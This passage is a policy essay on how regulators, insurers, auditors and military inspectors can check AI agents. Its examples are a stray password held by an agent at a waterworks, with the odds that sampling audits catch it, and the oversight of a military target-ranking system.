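The operator sees more of a system's behavior than anyone else, but has an interest in finding nothing wrong. The EU AI Act classes the infrastructure systems in Annex III as high-risk, yet it lets the provider assess its own product without an outside body. The user must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so a regulator can examine them later.

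An operator also depends on its supplier for information. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) lists the scope of an agent's permissions as one of the factors that determine its risk, and discusses contract terms such as audit rights and incident reporting. A large customer may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small waterworks may have to accept the standard ones. Dickinson Wright reports that one major provider's terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

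The stray password is a good test of all four. A regulator who inspects the waterworks' access list will find the account's owner, a correctly authorised employee, but no mention of an agent. An insurer will find a ticked box confirming that the contractor manages its passwords. An auditor might find the password, but only by examining the agent that holds it, and sampling detects widespread carelessness much better than a single dangerous exception. If the contractor runs 200 agents and the auditor examines 20 at random, the chance of including that one is 10%. If 20 of the 200 agents held stray passwords, the chance of finding at least one would be about 89%.

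The contractor could do better with an inexpensive program that searches every folder for passwords across all 200 agents. A useful rule might therefore require this search and have the auditor test it, for example by planting a fake password and timing how long the contractor takes to notice it.

Unlike the others, insurers can charge careless operators more without waiting for a law, but they have a financial stake only in the losses they cover. As a hypothetical example, if a waterworks has a policy worth up to $50 million and contaminated water could do $2 billion of damage, the insurer would cover only the first 2.5% of that damage. It will push the waterworks to prevent common, moderate accidents, but has much less reason to pay for protection against the worst one. Pathogen laboratories present the same problem on a larger scale.

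Most of these checkers don't exist for the target-ranking agent. Governments generally bear their own military losses, so no insurer examines the system, and an outside auditor would need a security clearance to see anything useful. The remaining checkers are the military's own inspectors and the legislators who oversee the military. They could examine the targeting records that the Senate's draft defence bill would require, provided the system records what it ranked low as well as what it ranked high.
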